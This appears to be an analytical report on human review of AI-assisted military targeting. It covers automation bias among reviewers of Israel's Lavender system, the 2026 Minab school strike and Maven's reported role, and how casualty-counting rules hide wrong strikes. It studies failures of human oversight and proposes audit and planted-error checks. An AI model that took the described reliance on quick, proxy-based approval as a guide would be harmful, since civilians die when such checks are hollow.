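Several studies cited in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* found that people trust an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one. This is sensible, but people also extend the extra trust to cases in which the machine is wrong, and they see fewer errors that would remind them to check. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

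A reviewer may even be right to think that the software is usually correct when he disagrees with it. Suppose he judges each person independently of the software, and is right 70 per cent of the time about both fighters and civilians. He reviews 100 people recommended as targets, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians. He will doubt the recommendation for 27 of the fighters and 7 of the civilians, so the software is right in 27 of the 34 cases he doubts, or 79 per cent. If he notices this pattern, he may decide that his doubts are worthless.

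A reviewer's doubts are still useful. When he has them, the chance that the person is a civilian rises from 10 to about 21 per cent, which is a strong reason to look for more evidence before anyone fires. A reviewer who must approve or reject at once cannot use his doubts this way, and he will learn to suppress them.

Errors can also be harder to catch when they are rare. In laboratory searches modelled on airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of the weapons when weapons are rare. They stop searching sooner and more readily answer that there is no weapon. One error in ten is not especially rare by the standards of those experiments. But how common a reviewer expects errors to be depends on how many he finds, and a Lavender reviewer who checked only the voice could find very few.

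If 95 per cent of the false positives were men, the voice check would catch an error in only one recommendation in 200. A reviewer handling 50 names a day would hear a woman about once every four days. The software would seem to him to be right 99.5 per cent of the time, although only 90 per cent of its recommendations were correct. Each error he missed would look like a correct recommendation and give him another reason to check less. The army had stopped listening to relatives' calls after strikes on junior targets, so he was unlikely to find out about these errors later.

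This fits B.'s account, but it is an inference from other kinds of work. None of the three experiments varied how often the software was wrong or kept people at the task for weeks, so their results may understate automation bias among reviewers of an accurate system. A better test would give serving officers hundreds of realistic files, with nine in ten recommendations correct, and measure how many of the errors they caught in the first hour and in the last.

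### The USS Vincennes

Making reviewers suspicious of software in general would also be dangerous. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had recognised the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. This account simplifies a confused few minutes in which crew members reported that the aircraft was descending while the ship's equipment recorded it climbing. In either version, the crew would have done better to trust their instruments.

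The harm from distrusting a machine depends on what it recommends. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a recommendation to attack lets a fighter survive for the time being, but civilians may die if he wrongly rejects a warning that an aircraft is an airliner, or that the face in a photograph does not match the man in the file. Lavender recommended only attacks, so its reviewers' distrust would mostly have caused the army to miss targets. The same officers might also receive warnings from facial recognition or a no-strike list, and a general habit of doubting computers would make them more likely to dismiss those warnings.

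A military could reduce both dangers by requiring both the human and the machine to support an attack, so that either could halt it. The Vincennes crew would then have had to resolve the conflict between their own view and their instrument readings before firing. Under such a rule, some lawful targets would escape, and in a real emergency people could die waiting for an answer.

### Which review designs have evidence behind them

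A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The cadets did this, and so did Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so recording a judgement first may have helped without being enough. It also leaves a record, which an army could use to send every disagreement with the machine to a second reviewer, including those in which the first reviewer later accepted the machine's answer.

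Lavender's reviewers could not judge independently of the software, because they saw only names it had already flagged. To hide whether the software had flagged someone, the army would have had to mix in names that the software had not flagged.

There is some direct evidence that making people think before they accept advice reduces excessive trust in AI. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that found this effect, and they suggest requiring a pause for thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. But the experiment was about planning healthy meals. A person choosing a meal can usually judge the ingredients, whereas a targeting analyst whose file contains little information gains none by pausing.

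Explanations are less dependable. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The Israeli experiments tested explanations in a targeting task, but approval rates alone cannot show whether reviewers caught more errors.

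None of these targeting experiments tested whether reviewers should give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only a refusal needs a written explanation, approval is less work, which gives a busy reviewer an incentive to approve. Requiring a reason for both would remove that difference, but reviewers might soon paste the same sentence into every file. To prevent this, the form could ask for one fact that did not come from the software.

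Planting known errors has a longer record outside targeting. Airport security services insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE proposes a similar approach for military commanders, using simulations to teach them to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally. It also says the IDF's procedures promote critical use of such systems, but gives no test results to support this.

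For strike recommendations, planted cases would be most useful if they resembled the software's real mistakes, such as flagging a policeman or a militant's brother. A reviewer who checked only for a man's voice would pass them all. If one name in 20 was planted, a reviewer handling 50 names a day would see about 17 planted names a week, enough for a commander to notice quickly if the reviewer was passing them. The army would need a reliable way to remove the planted names before they led to an attack. It would also have to avoid planting so many that reviewers lost all faith in the software, as many of the Australian trainees did.

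Auditing approvals would mean fully investigating a random sample of the names that reviewers had passed. The Israeli army manually checked a sample to audit the software, but Abraham's sources mention no similar audit of the reviewers' decisions. None of the targeting experiments tested one either. Auditors would also need evidence that the original reviewer did not have.

All of these designs assume that the army wants its reviewers to find errors. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the criteria for evaluating staff determine whether people exercise judgement or treat it as friction. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with a biased operator. An officer who effectively has to treat Lavender's recommendations as orders, as Abraham's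 sources said they did, may stop checking them even without automation bias.

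## Why institutions settle for the quick check

An analyst who spends an hour reviewing each name gets through fewer names in a day and rejects some of them, so the army has fewer targets. His commanders notice the shortage at once, but they may never hear about the people a better review would have spared.

### Demand for targets

B. told Abraham that he and his colleagues were under constant pressure to supply more targets. "They really shouted at us," he said, because the army was working through its targets very quickly. On days when it was short of targets, the army lowered Lavender's threshold. A lower threshold adds names without any new intelligence, and a shorter review lets more of them through. Both raise the number of approved targets the same day, but that number doesn't show the extra errors.

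Army officers could tell that the quality of the targets was falling. B. said it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on the police officers and civil defence staff whom the software was then marking, because they did not really endanger soldiers. Each name also mattered less because the list was so long. Another officer, C., said that when the army called off an attack, the staff moved on because they had "another 36,000 waiting".

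Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, set out the reasoning in his 2021 book. He called humans a "bottleneck" in finding and approving new targets, and complained that no number of staff could produce enough targets per day. He wrote that software could supply tens of thousands, while humans would still make the decision to attack.

If software multiplies the proposals and the number of reviewers stays the same, each proposal gets less time. The staff hours needed to spend an hour on each of 50 names would allow about five seconds for each of 37,000. Sariel wrote the book before the war, so it isn't evidence of what anyone ordered in October 2023, but it shows that a senior commander already saw human approval as a limit on output.

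### What an hour per name would cost

The table shows how long it would take to review all 37,000 of Lavender's potential targets once, assuming ten-hour working days. Three minutes and five hours are the shortest and longest times The Washington Post reported for Israeli reviews in 2024. The two staff sizes come from CSIS's comparison of targeting cells with and without Maven.

| Time per name | Total hours | 20 reviewers | 2,000 reviewers |
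|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 day | 6 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 9 days | 56 minutes |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 185 days | 2 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 925 days | 9 days |

A staff of 2,000 could spend an hour on every name in two days, but a staff of 20 has time for only the shortest reviews in a fast campaign. When an army uses software to cut its targeting staff, it also limits, perhaps without noticing, how long reviewers can spend on each name.

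The quick check looks efficient. If 95 per cent of Lavender's false positives were men, listening for a man's voice would find one error for every 67 minutes of work, while an hour-long review of each target that found all 3,700 errors would take ten hours per error. A manager comparing those figures might choose the voice check, although it would miss 3,515 of the errors. Ten hours of an analyst's time is well worth spending to save a man's life and the lives of the family in the house with him.

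One of Abraham's sources thought it worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander, but did not want to "invest manpower and time" in checking a junior militant. He accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person as a result. The army also economised on weapons, and three sources said it used only unguided bombs on the junior men Lavender had marked.

A minor target may not be worth an expensive bomb, but that is a much weaker reason to check the target's file less carefully. How much checking a file needs depends on how likely it is to be wrong. The army knew least about the junior men because it had not tracked them before the war, so the files it checked least were also the weakest.

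### Speed as the measure of success

The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 is less reassuring if software has reduced human analysis as well as clerical work, and a rough calculation suggests it has. Maven's founder, Drew Cukor, recalled that analysts had once spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis. At that rate, 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. Even if a cell of 20 did nothing but analysis, it could give each target only a third as much human analysis while matching the earlier output. The comparison is rough because a targeting cell also includes planners and Cukor was speaking from memory.

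A unit can raise its number of targets per day and per person by checking less. Neither measure gets worse when the unit hits the wrong building, unless somebody counts the errors separately. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days of the Iran war and warned that the mechanisms for human review were underfunded.

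The Pentagon has kept investing in faster decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg planned to speed up AI-enabled decisions and make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. The article appeared on 21 March, three weeks after an American missile hit a school on the first day of the war.

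### Who gets the blame

A reviewer who wrongly rejects a real fighter may later learn the names of the people that fighter killed. Lavender's reviewers had personal reasons to fear this, since B. said that everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October. But they would probably hear nothing more about a civilian they had wrongly approved as a target, because the army had stopped listening to relatives' calls after such strikes.

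The army's rules also gave a reviewer some protection from blame. A source who used Lavender said that mistakes "were treated statistically" and that the protocol was to go ahead even without knowing that the machine was right in a particular case. An officer who approved a wrong name had followed the protocol, and the log would show his approval, whereas refusing meant relying on his own judgement against a system that the army had tested at 90 per cent accuracy. It would be natural for him to approve, but this is an inference from how the army organised the work, since Abraham's sources talked about pressure and lack of time, not about protecting themselves.

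Armies sometimes punish the people responsible for a wrong strike, as General McChrystal did when he reprimanded four officers over the strike on a convoy in Uruzgan. But someone has to investigate and find the mistake first. That investigation can stall even when most of the dead are children and the strike is known worldwide, as with the school strike in Iran.

### The strike on the Minab school

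On 28 February 2026, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran, with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Navy ships fire at coordinates planners have already chosen. No published account mentions a crew following the target on video, as crews had in Uruzgan and Kabul, so the best chance to catch the mistake came before the launch.

AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Teachers learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40 and called parents to pick up their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a ride, but they said their father was on the way. He heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Missiles struck at least five buildings in the compound, which the school shared with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military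 force.

The death toll is still uncertain. Airwars spent months identifying the victims and named 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. This count is the firmest minimum because it rests on identified people, and Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157, while Minab's prosecutor counted 156, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168. AP gives that figure as the total, but CNN gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. Other reports range from 175 to about 180. The blast left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet that day, and months later nobody had published a full list of names.

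### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separating it from the rest went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and the building had three public entrances. The school had painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Anyone who compared an old image with a new one could have seen that the site had changed.

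The Decoder recounts a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. An American official told AP that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to military commands, still coded the building as a military site when the data reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

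The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies. Keeping such records current is slow and does not add to the day's total of targets, and in this case it would have removed one. The DIA had also given priority to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, so it had paid less attention to its records on Iran's navy by the time President Trump made the navy a main target.

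These problems predate AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for an arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, made a similar complaint after Minab. He called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

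### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Checking outdated records before an attack can prevent deaths. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with current satellite images. In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had been warned that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was years old. According to Common Dreams' account of the report, those targets "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) noted that the alerts were embedded in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

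The commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. They were anonymous, and the Pentagon has released nothing that confirms or contradicts them. But their account fits the preliminary findings *The New York Times* reported in March, in which investigators blamed outdated data and could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked it.

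### The unpublished inquiry

Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts had completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, and that these pointed to an American strike. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened.

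A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation by an officer outside Central Command had replaced the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. Cohen's other sources disagreed, and said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews, although these might have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran to avoid the same mistake.

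One source connected the delay to a dispute in 2025, when the DIA carried out a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without waiting for a request. The assessment contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. The White House was furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The source said senior leaders did not want a repeat after Minab. If that is right, officials had learned that producing an accurate assessment of a strike was risky, which makes reviewers even less likely to hear about their errors.

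The outside officer submitted a report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Asked about the strike in June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Cooper's command was still reviewing the findings in July, when an official said the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the Pentagon for a release date. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a subsequent Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had published nothing by 23 October.

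The fullest public official finding comes from the UN mission, a panel of independent experts. In September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that had missed the base. This is consistent with the preliminary American account that officers aimed at the building because they thought it was military. The White House and the State Department rejected the report and attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the panel, but gave no other explanation of the strike.

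### What part AI played

Many people suspected AI at first, partly because Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said this suspicion was wrong. They said the base was a fixed site on a list that analysts had built over decades. By their account, people had missed the changes in the images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Officials briefed on the military's investigation also told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

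Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school. That is plausible if someone had asked the software to search. But Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day while military records still described it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The same people said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes.

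The two accounts can be reconciled. People let the record go out of date, and Maven then apparently moved the site from a very long list to a short one. A busy officer could easily have taken the recommendation as a second reason to attack. But if Maven relied on the same outdated record, its recommendation added no evidence that the building was military.

Claude's part is less clear. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas *The New York Times* wrote that it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Defense One (2026) objected to descriptions of a "Claude-based system" because Claude is one component of Maven. No public evidence establishes whether Claude processed anything about the school.

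David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, but none of the main accounts contradicts it. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack. Petraeus's remark did not specify what the human had checked. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses had told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

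### A reduced check or a skipped one

Minab resembles the Lavender case if reviewers approved the building because it was on the target list. The listing would then have been a proxy for the fact that mattered, whether the building was still a military site in February 2026. It would have been an even weaker proxy than a man's voice, which at least gave Lavender's reviewers information that was not in the file. Every building that reaches the reviewer is on the list, whether or not it is a lawful target, so confirming the listing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot catch any errors.

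Some evidence points to such a check in the years before the war. The Los Angeles Times reported that the military reviewed the building several times without updating the database. According to a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The letter relies partly on press reports, and nobody has said publicly what revalidation involved. But it is hard to see how a reviewer could have compared current images with old ones without questioning the target.

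If CNN's sources are right, automation bias does not explain what happened in the final weeks, because commanders knew that the data were old and chose not to have them checked again. The alerts came from the Pentagon's own targeting platform, so the commanders were overriding a machine's warning. That is closer to the usual account of the USS Vincennes than to B.'s work with Lavender. Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, after cuts to their staff.

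It is unclear whether human reviewers looked at the targets again before the strike. Albergotti's sources said they would normally have done so 24 to 48 hours beforehand, but the sources were describing common practice. It is also unclear whether anyone requested vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

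The military most likely settled for a reduced check for years, then skipped the check that could have compensated for it. The first failure let an old label pass as a verified fact. The second is worse because commanders had reportedly been told that the label might not be verified.

### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to hurry at the start of a war. Surprise does not last, and an enemy that survives the first day can disperse and shoot back. The base in Minab belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. A delay to check one building might have left ships or missiles intact elsewhere, and American sailors could have died. One of the Israeli officers told Abraham that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target."

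Faster software might also make targeting safer. Some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a human to examine. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each accident attracts more attention. He concedes that automation also allows many more strikes, and so could "make deadly errors at scale". If software halved the share of wrong targets but let an army strike ten times as many targets, the army would hit five times as many wrong ones.

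The strongest objection to the argument for speed is that the argument applies to only some targets. A RUSI commentary acknowledges that armies hit outdated targets long before AI. Its question is whether the process still forces someone to check that the data are current. It contrasts Minab with Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had confirmed every pairing of weapon and target beforehand. Midnight Hammer was a far smaller operation, but the building in Minab was not going to move, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began.

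The records were already about nine years out of date, and checking them against current images would not have taken long. At an hour each, 1,000 fixed targets would take 1,000 hours, or one ten-hour day for 100 analysts. According to *The New York Times*, the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional commands. Some targets would need more than an hour, and those analysts had other work, but the delay would probably still have been a matter of days.

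How long the check would have taken also matters in law, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take them. A commander who has minutes to hit a missile launcher before it drives away can say that a fuller check was not feasible. That defence is much weaker for a building that had been on the list for years. If time was short, the commanders could have attacked the sites with current data first and held back those with a warning until someone had looked at a recent picture.

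## How casualty classification hides the errors

Most of the dead at the Minab school were children, so nobody could record them as fighters. But when a mistaken strike kills only men, the mistake can disappear from the records, depending on the army's *casualty classification*, its rule for recording each dead person as a fighter or a civilian. If the army presumes that dead men were fighters, it treats being male as evidence of being a fighter, as its reviewers may have done before the strike. A civilian man they approved as a target on that basis will then also be missing from the count of civilian dead.

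### One strike, four counts

Suppose a strike kills the militant commander it targeted and five other men. Two of the five were fighters and three were civilians, so half of the six dead were lawful targets. The table shows how different counting methods would record these deaths.

| Method of counting | Civilians recorded | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each man's true status | 3 | 50% |
| Every man is a fighter unless evidence clears him | 0 | 100% |
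| Only men identified by name are fighters | 5 | 17% |
| Did the target die? | Not counted | 100% |

If an army presumes that men are fighters, it counts every man killed in this example as a fighter and records no errors. If it counts only the fighters it can name, it makes the opposite mistake and misses any fighters among the other five men, because it knows only the commander's name. If it checks only whether the target died, it leaves the other five out of the calculation.

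The presumption that dead men were fighters hides the most errors when reviewers have already checked that the targets are male. If 95 per cent of the false positives on Lavender's list were men, the voice check would leave 3,515 errors, all of them men. An army that killed those men and counted every dead man as a fighter would record no wrong targets. It would record none whether the software's precision was 50 per cent or 99 per cent, so a clean record would not be evidence of accuracy.

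If the army struck a home because it had mistaken a civilian man for a fighter, it would still count the women and children killed there as civilians. But it would record their deaths as collateral damage from killing a fighter, and nothing in the record would show that the man was a civilian too.

### The rule reported in 2012

In May 2012, *The New York Times*, citing several officials, reported that the Obama administration's method of counting deaths from drone strikes "in effect" treated every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death. Such intelligence was probably rare, since the agencies had little reason to keep investigating a man they had already recorded as an enemy.

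In June 2011, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that the strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in almost a year. According to *The New York Times*, the counting method allowed him to say this. Brennan may have described the records accurately, but records kept that way could not show how many civilian men had died. Another senior official put the number of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan under Obama in single digits, when the lowest independent estimates were in the high double digits.

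The White House declined to comment on the record. An official who spoke to ProPublica anonymously said the report was "not wrong" about houses where the United States knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack. The United States assumed that all fighting-age men in such a house were involved. The official argued that these groups were too paranoid to let anyone but trusted people near them.

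That inference is sensible for a bomb workshop but much weaker for a road or a market, and "strike zone" could include either. The official therefore confirmed a narrower practice than the one the newspaper had described. It was also unclear whether the rule covered military strikes as well as the CIA's, and whether it was new. But former military and intelligence officials told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2016 that the practice had existed until recently, according to The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll*.

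### "Enemy killed in action"

The military used a similar presumption in Operation Haymaker, a campaign to hunt members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of northeastern Afghanistan. The Drone Papers contain figures from the campaign. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* explains that each mission targeted one person, and that the military called killing or capturing that person a "jackpot". The military labelled people who died in the airstrikes EKIA, for "enemy killed in action".

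The intelligence source who leaked the documents said the military used this label unless evidence proved that the dead person was not a military-age male or not an enemy combatant. The documents compare raids with airstrikes over five months in 2012.

| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Jackpots divided by missions | 48% | 70% |

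By the military's measure, the airstrikes were much more successful than the raids. But each airstrike killed between five and six people on average, and only about 12 per cent of the dead were the people the military was looking for, known as "jackpots". (It is unclear whether the count of 155 dead includes the jackpots; if it does not, the figure is 11 per cent.) Over 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced 35 jackpots. The 27 raids killed two people and captured 61.

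The documents reveal little about who the other 88 per cent were, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were civilians. A Taliban commander's companions may well be Taliban. The source thought these people were mostly groups of men or teenage boys, killed because intelligence suggested that the target might be among them. The label EKIA does not distinguish fighters from civilians, so nobody can use it to work out how many of each died.

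The military could label a dead man an enemy before confirming his identity, as it did after a strike aimed at Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander. In the autumn of 2012, a Reaper drone watched a compound where Munib was known to sleep and where analysts had picked up a signal linked to him. Five military-age males were in the area. The crew matched one of them to the signal and killed him. The military's summary recorded him as an enemy killed in action while confirmation that he was Munib was still pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. Either NATO disguised a drone strike as a ground operation, or the drone had killed somebody else, whom the military had already recorded as an enemy.

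Another slide covers a year of special operations across Afghanistan and lists only 14 events with civilian casualties in more than 1,800 night operations. Troops reported firing shots in fewer than 9 per cent of missions, which makes the low figure less implausible. But the source, who had read reports written after such operations, called it "highly suspect" and said the true number was much higher.

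He thought his colleagues knew about the problem. The labelling process was "insane", he told The Intercept, "but we've made ourselves comfortable with that."

### Official and independent counts

In July 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the US government's first overall count of deaths from drone and other counterterrorism strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) lists 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants killed. By this count, civilians made up between 2 and 5 per cent of the dead.

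ODNI also denied the counting rule. It said that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that the government did not deem every such man near a target to be a combatant. This denial is weak on its own, because the rule reported in 2012 also allowed for exceptions. ODNI's much stronger statement was that its range for non-combatant deaths included people it had too little evidence to call combatants, which is the reverse of the presumption behind EKIA.

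Both accounts could be true if the agencies dropped the presumption before 2016, as the former officials told the *Los Angeles Times*. But ODNI gave no figures for individual strikes, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had reassessed the men killed in the earlier years.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period. Its lowest figure is more than three times the government's highest, 116. The difference would be accounted for if officials had misclassified 264 civilians as combatants, about one in ten of the people they recorded as combatants.

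The Bureau relied mainly on press reports, supplemented by field investigations and leaked documents. ODNI argued that government agencies could also use intercepts, informants and video from before and after each strike, and so could identify fighters whom outsiders mistook for civilians. It added that armed groups plant false stories in the local press. Both points are reasonable, since a militant's family may have good reason to say he was a civilian. But local reports can also misidentify civilians as militants when journalists repeat an official's description of the dead.

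The government's advantage in intelligence is smaller than it sounds if most of it comes from the air. The Open Society Foundations cited a study of 21 incidents in Afghanistan in which ground investigators had confirmed civilian casualties. The initial assessments from the air had missed the casualties in 19 of them, The Intercept reported. Somebody had thought these incidents worth investigating on the ground, so 19 in 21 is not the failure rate for all strikes, but it is a reason to distrust a low casualty count based on video.

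The two sides also defined civilians differently. ODNI's definition of non-combatants excluded anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense", a category that depends on the government's own view of whom it may attack.

Somalia shows the same gap on a smaller scale. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of strikes and raids there, while Airwars' highest estimate was about 70 times as many, according to The Intercept (2020). The two were a woman and a child, killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2023) reported that the Americans had mistaken them for an adult male and never knew how many people they had killed. No public evidence establishes that Africa Command presumed dead men to be fighters, but even under that presumption, it would still have had to acknowledge a woman and a child as civilians.

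The command has since confirmed three more deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 deaths and names 90 victims. The military sometimes accepts such findings. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), a Pentagon report that year acknowledged more than 140 civilian deaths in two 2025 strikes in Yemen, both of which Airwars had documented.

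### The named dead in Gaza

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that took the opposite approach from EKIA. Military intelligence had listed 47,653 people it considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, it had marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, 7,330 as certain and 1,570 as probable. The database held a specific piece of intelligence supporting each death marked as certain, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*.

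Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then. The journalists subtracted the 8,900 and inferred that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Counting only the certain deaths as fighters would raise that share to 86 per cent.

Critics objected mainly that this counts fighters as civilians if the army could not name them. *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (Mohr, 2025) sets out five objections from Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting, a group that criticises media coverage of Israel. Aizenberg is right that the list omits smaller armed groups, men who joined during the war, and fighters whose bodies nobody identified. The journalists' own sources had said that the true number of dead fighters was probably higher. Aizenberg also objected that the list leaves out Hamas's political wing, but politicians who take no part in the fighting are civilians under the law of war.

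His remaining objection was that the health ministry's total includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas. Later research makes it unlikely that the total was too high overall. Common Dreams' *Lancet Study Shows 75,000+ 'Killed Violently' in First 16 Months* (2026) reported an estimate of more than 75,000 violent deaths by early 2025, well above the ministry's count. The Forward acknowledged in *There's a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza* that civilian deaths might be undercounted, but said the number of dead fighters could be close to the 17,000 to 20,000 Israel had claimed.

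If 17,000 to 20,000 of the 53,000 dead were fighters, the civilian share would be 62 to 68 per cent. If 20,000 of 75,000 were, it would be 73 per cent. The words "at least" in +972's headline are too strong, because unnamed fighters could bring the share well below 83 per cent. But the army would have had to kill about 17,600 fighters it could not name, twice the number it could name, to reach the ratio of one civilian to one fighter that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024.

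All Israel News pointed out that most of the dead were "combat-aged males", which repeats the presumption behind EKIA. Most of the dead will be men if an army kills many fighters, but also if its reviewers reject female targets and approve any male one. In the same article, Andrew Fox of the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, made the better suggestion that researchers define "combatant" in advance, combine several kinds of evidence and publish their workings.

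The database is more useful for checking the army's own claims. In January 2025, the outgoing chief of staff said Israel had killed 20,000 militants. Four months later, the army could name fewer than half that many. Intelligence sources attributed the higher figure to an older count, which the army's Southern Command had made without a list of names. A security source said that early in the war the army had relied on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed.

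An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." He said that if he had believed the brigade he was with, he would have concluded that it had killed 200 per cent of the Hamas operatives in its area. A battalion in Rafah listed as terrorists about 100 people it had killed, though one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. *Haaretz* found that, of 200 supposed terrorists killed by one division, the army could verify only 10 as Hamas operatives. Some of the unarmed or unverified dead may still have belonged to Hamas, but these gaps are too large to ignore.

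Commanders had a reason to welcome high figures. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, sent his subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, known as the "war dashboard". One source said officers watched it like a football game. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former army ombudsman, said that treating deaths as a measure of success led people to lie about them.

In its first reply to +972, the army described its counting as a complex intelligence process and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after *The Guardian* asked about the same data, the army called the figures incorrect. It did not supply other figures or explain why its answer had changed.

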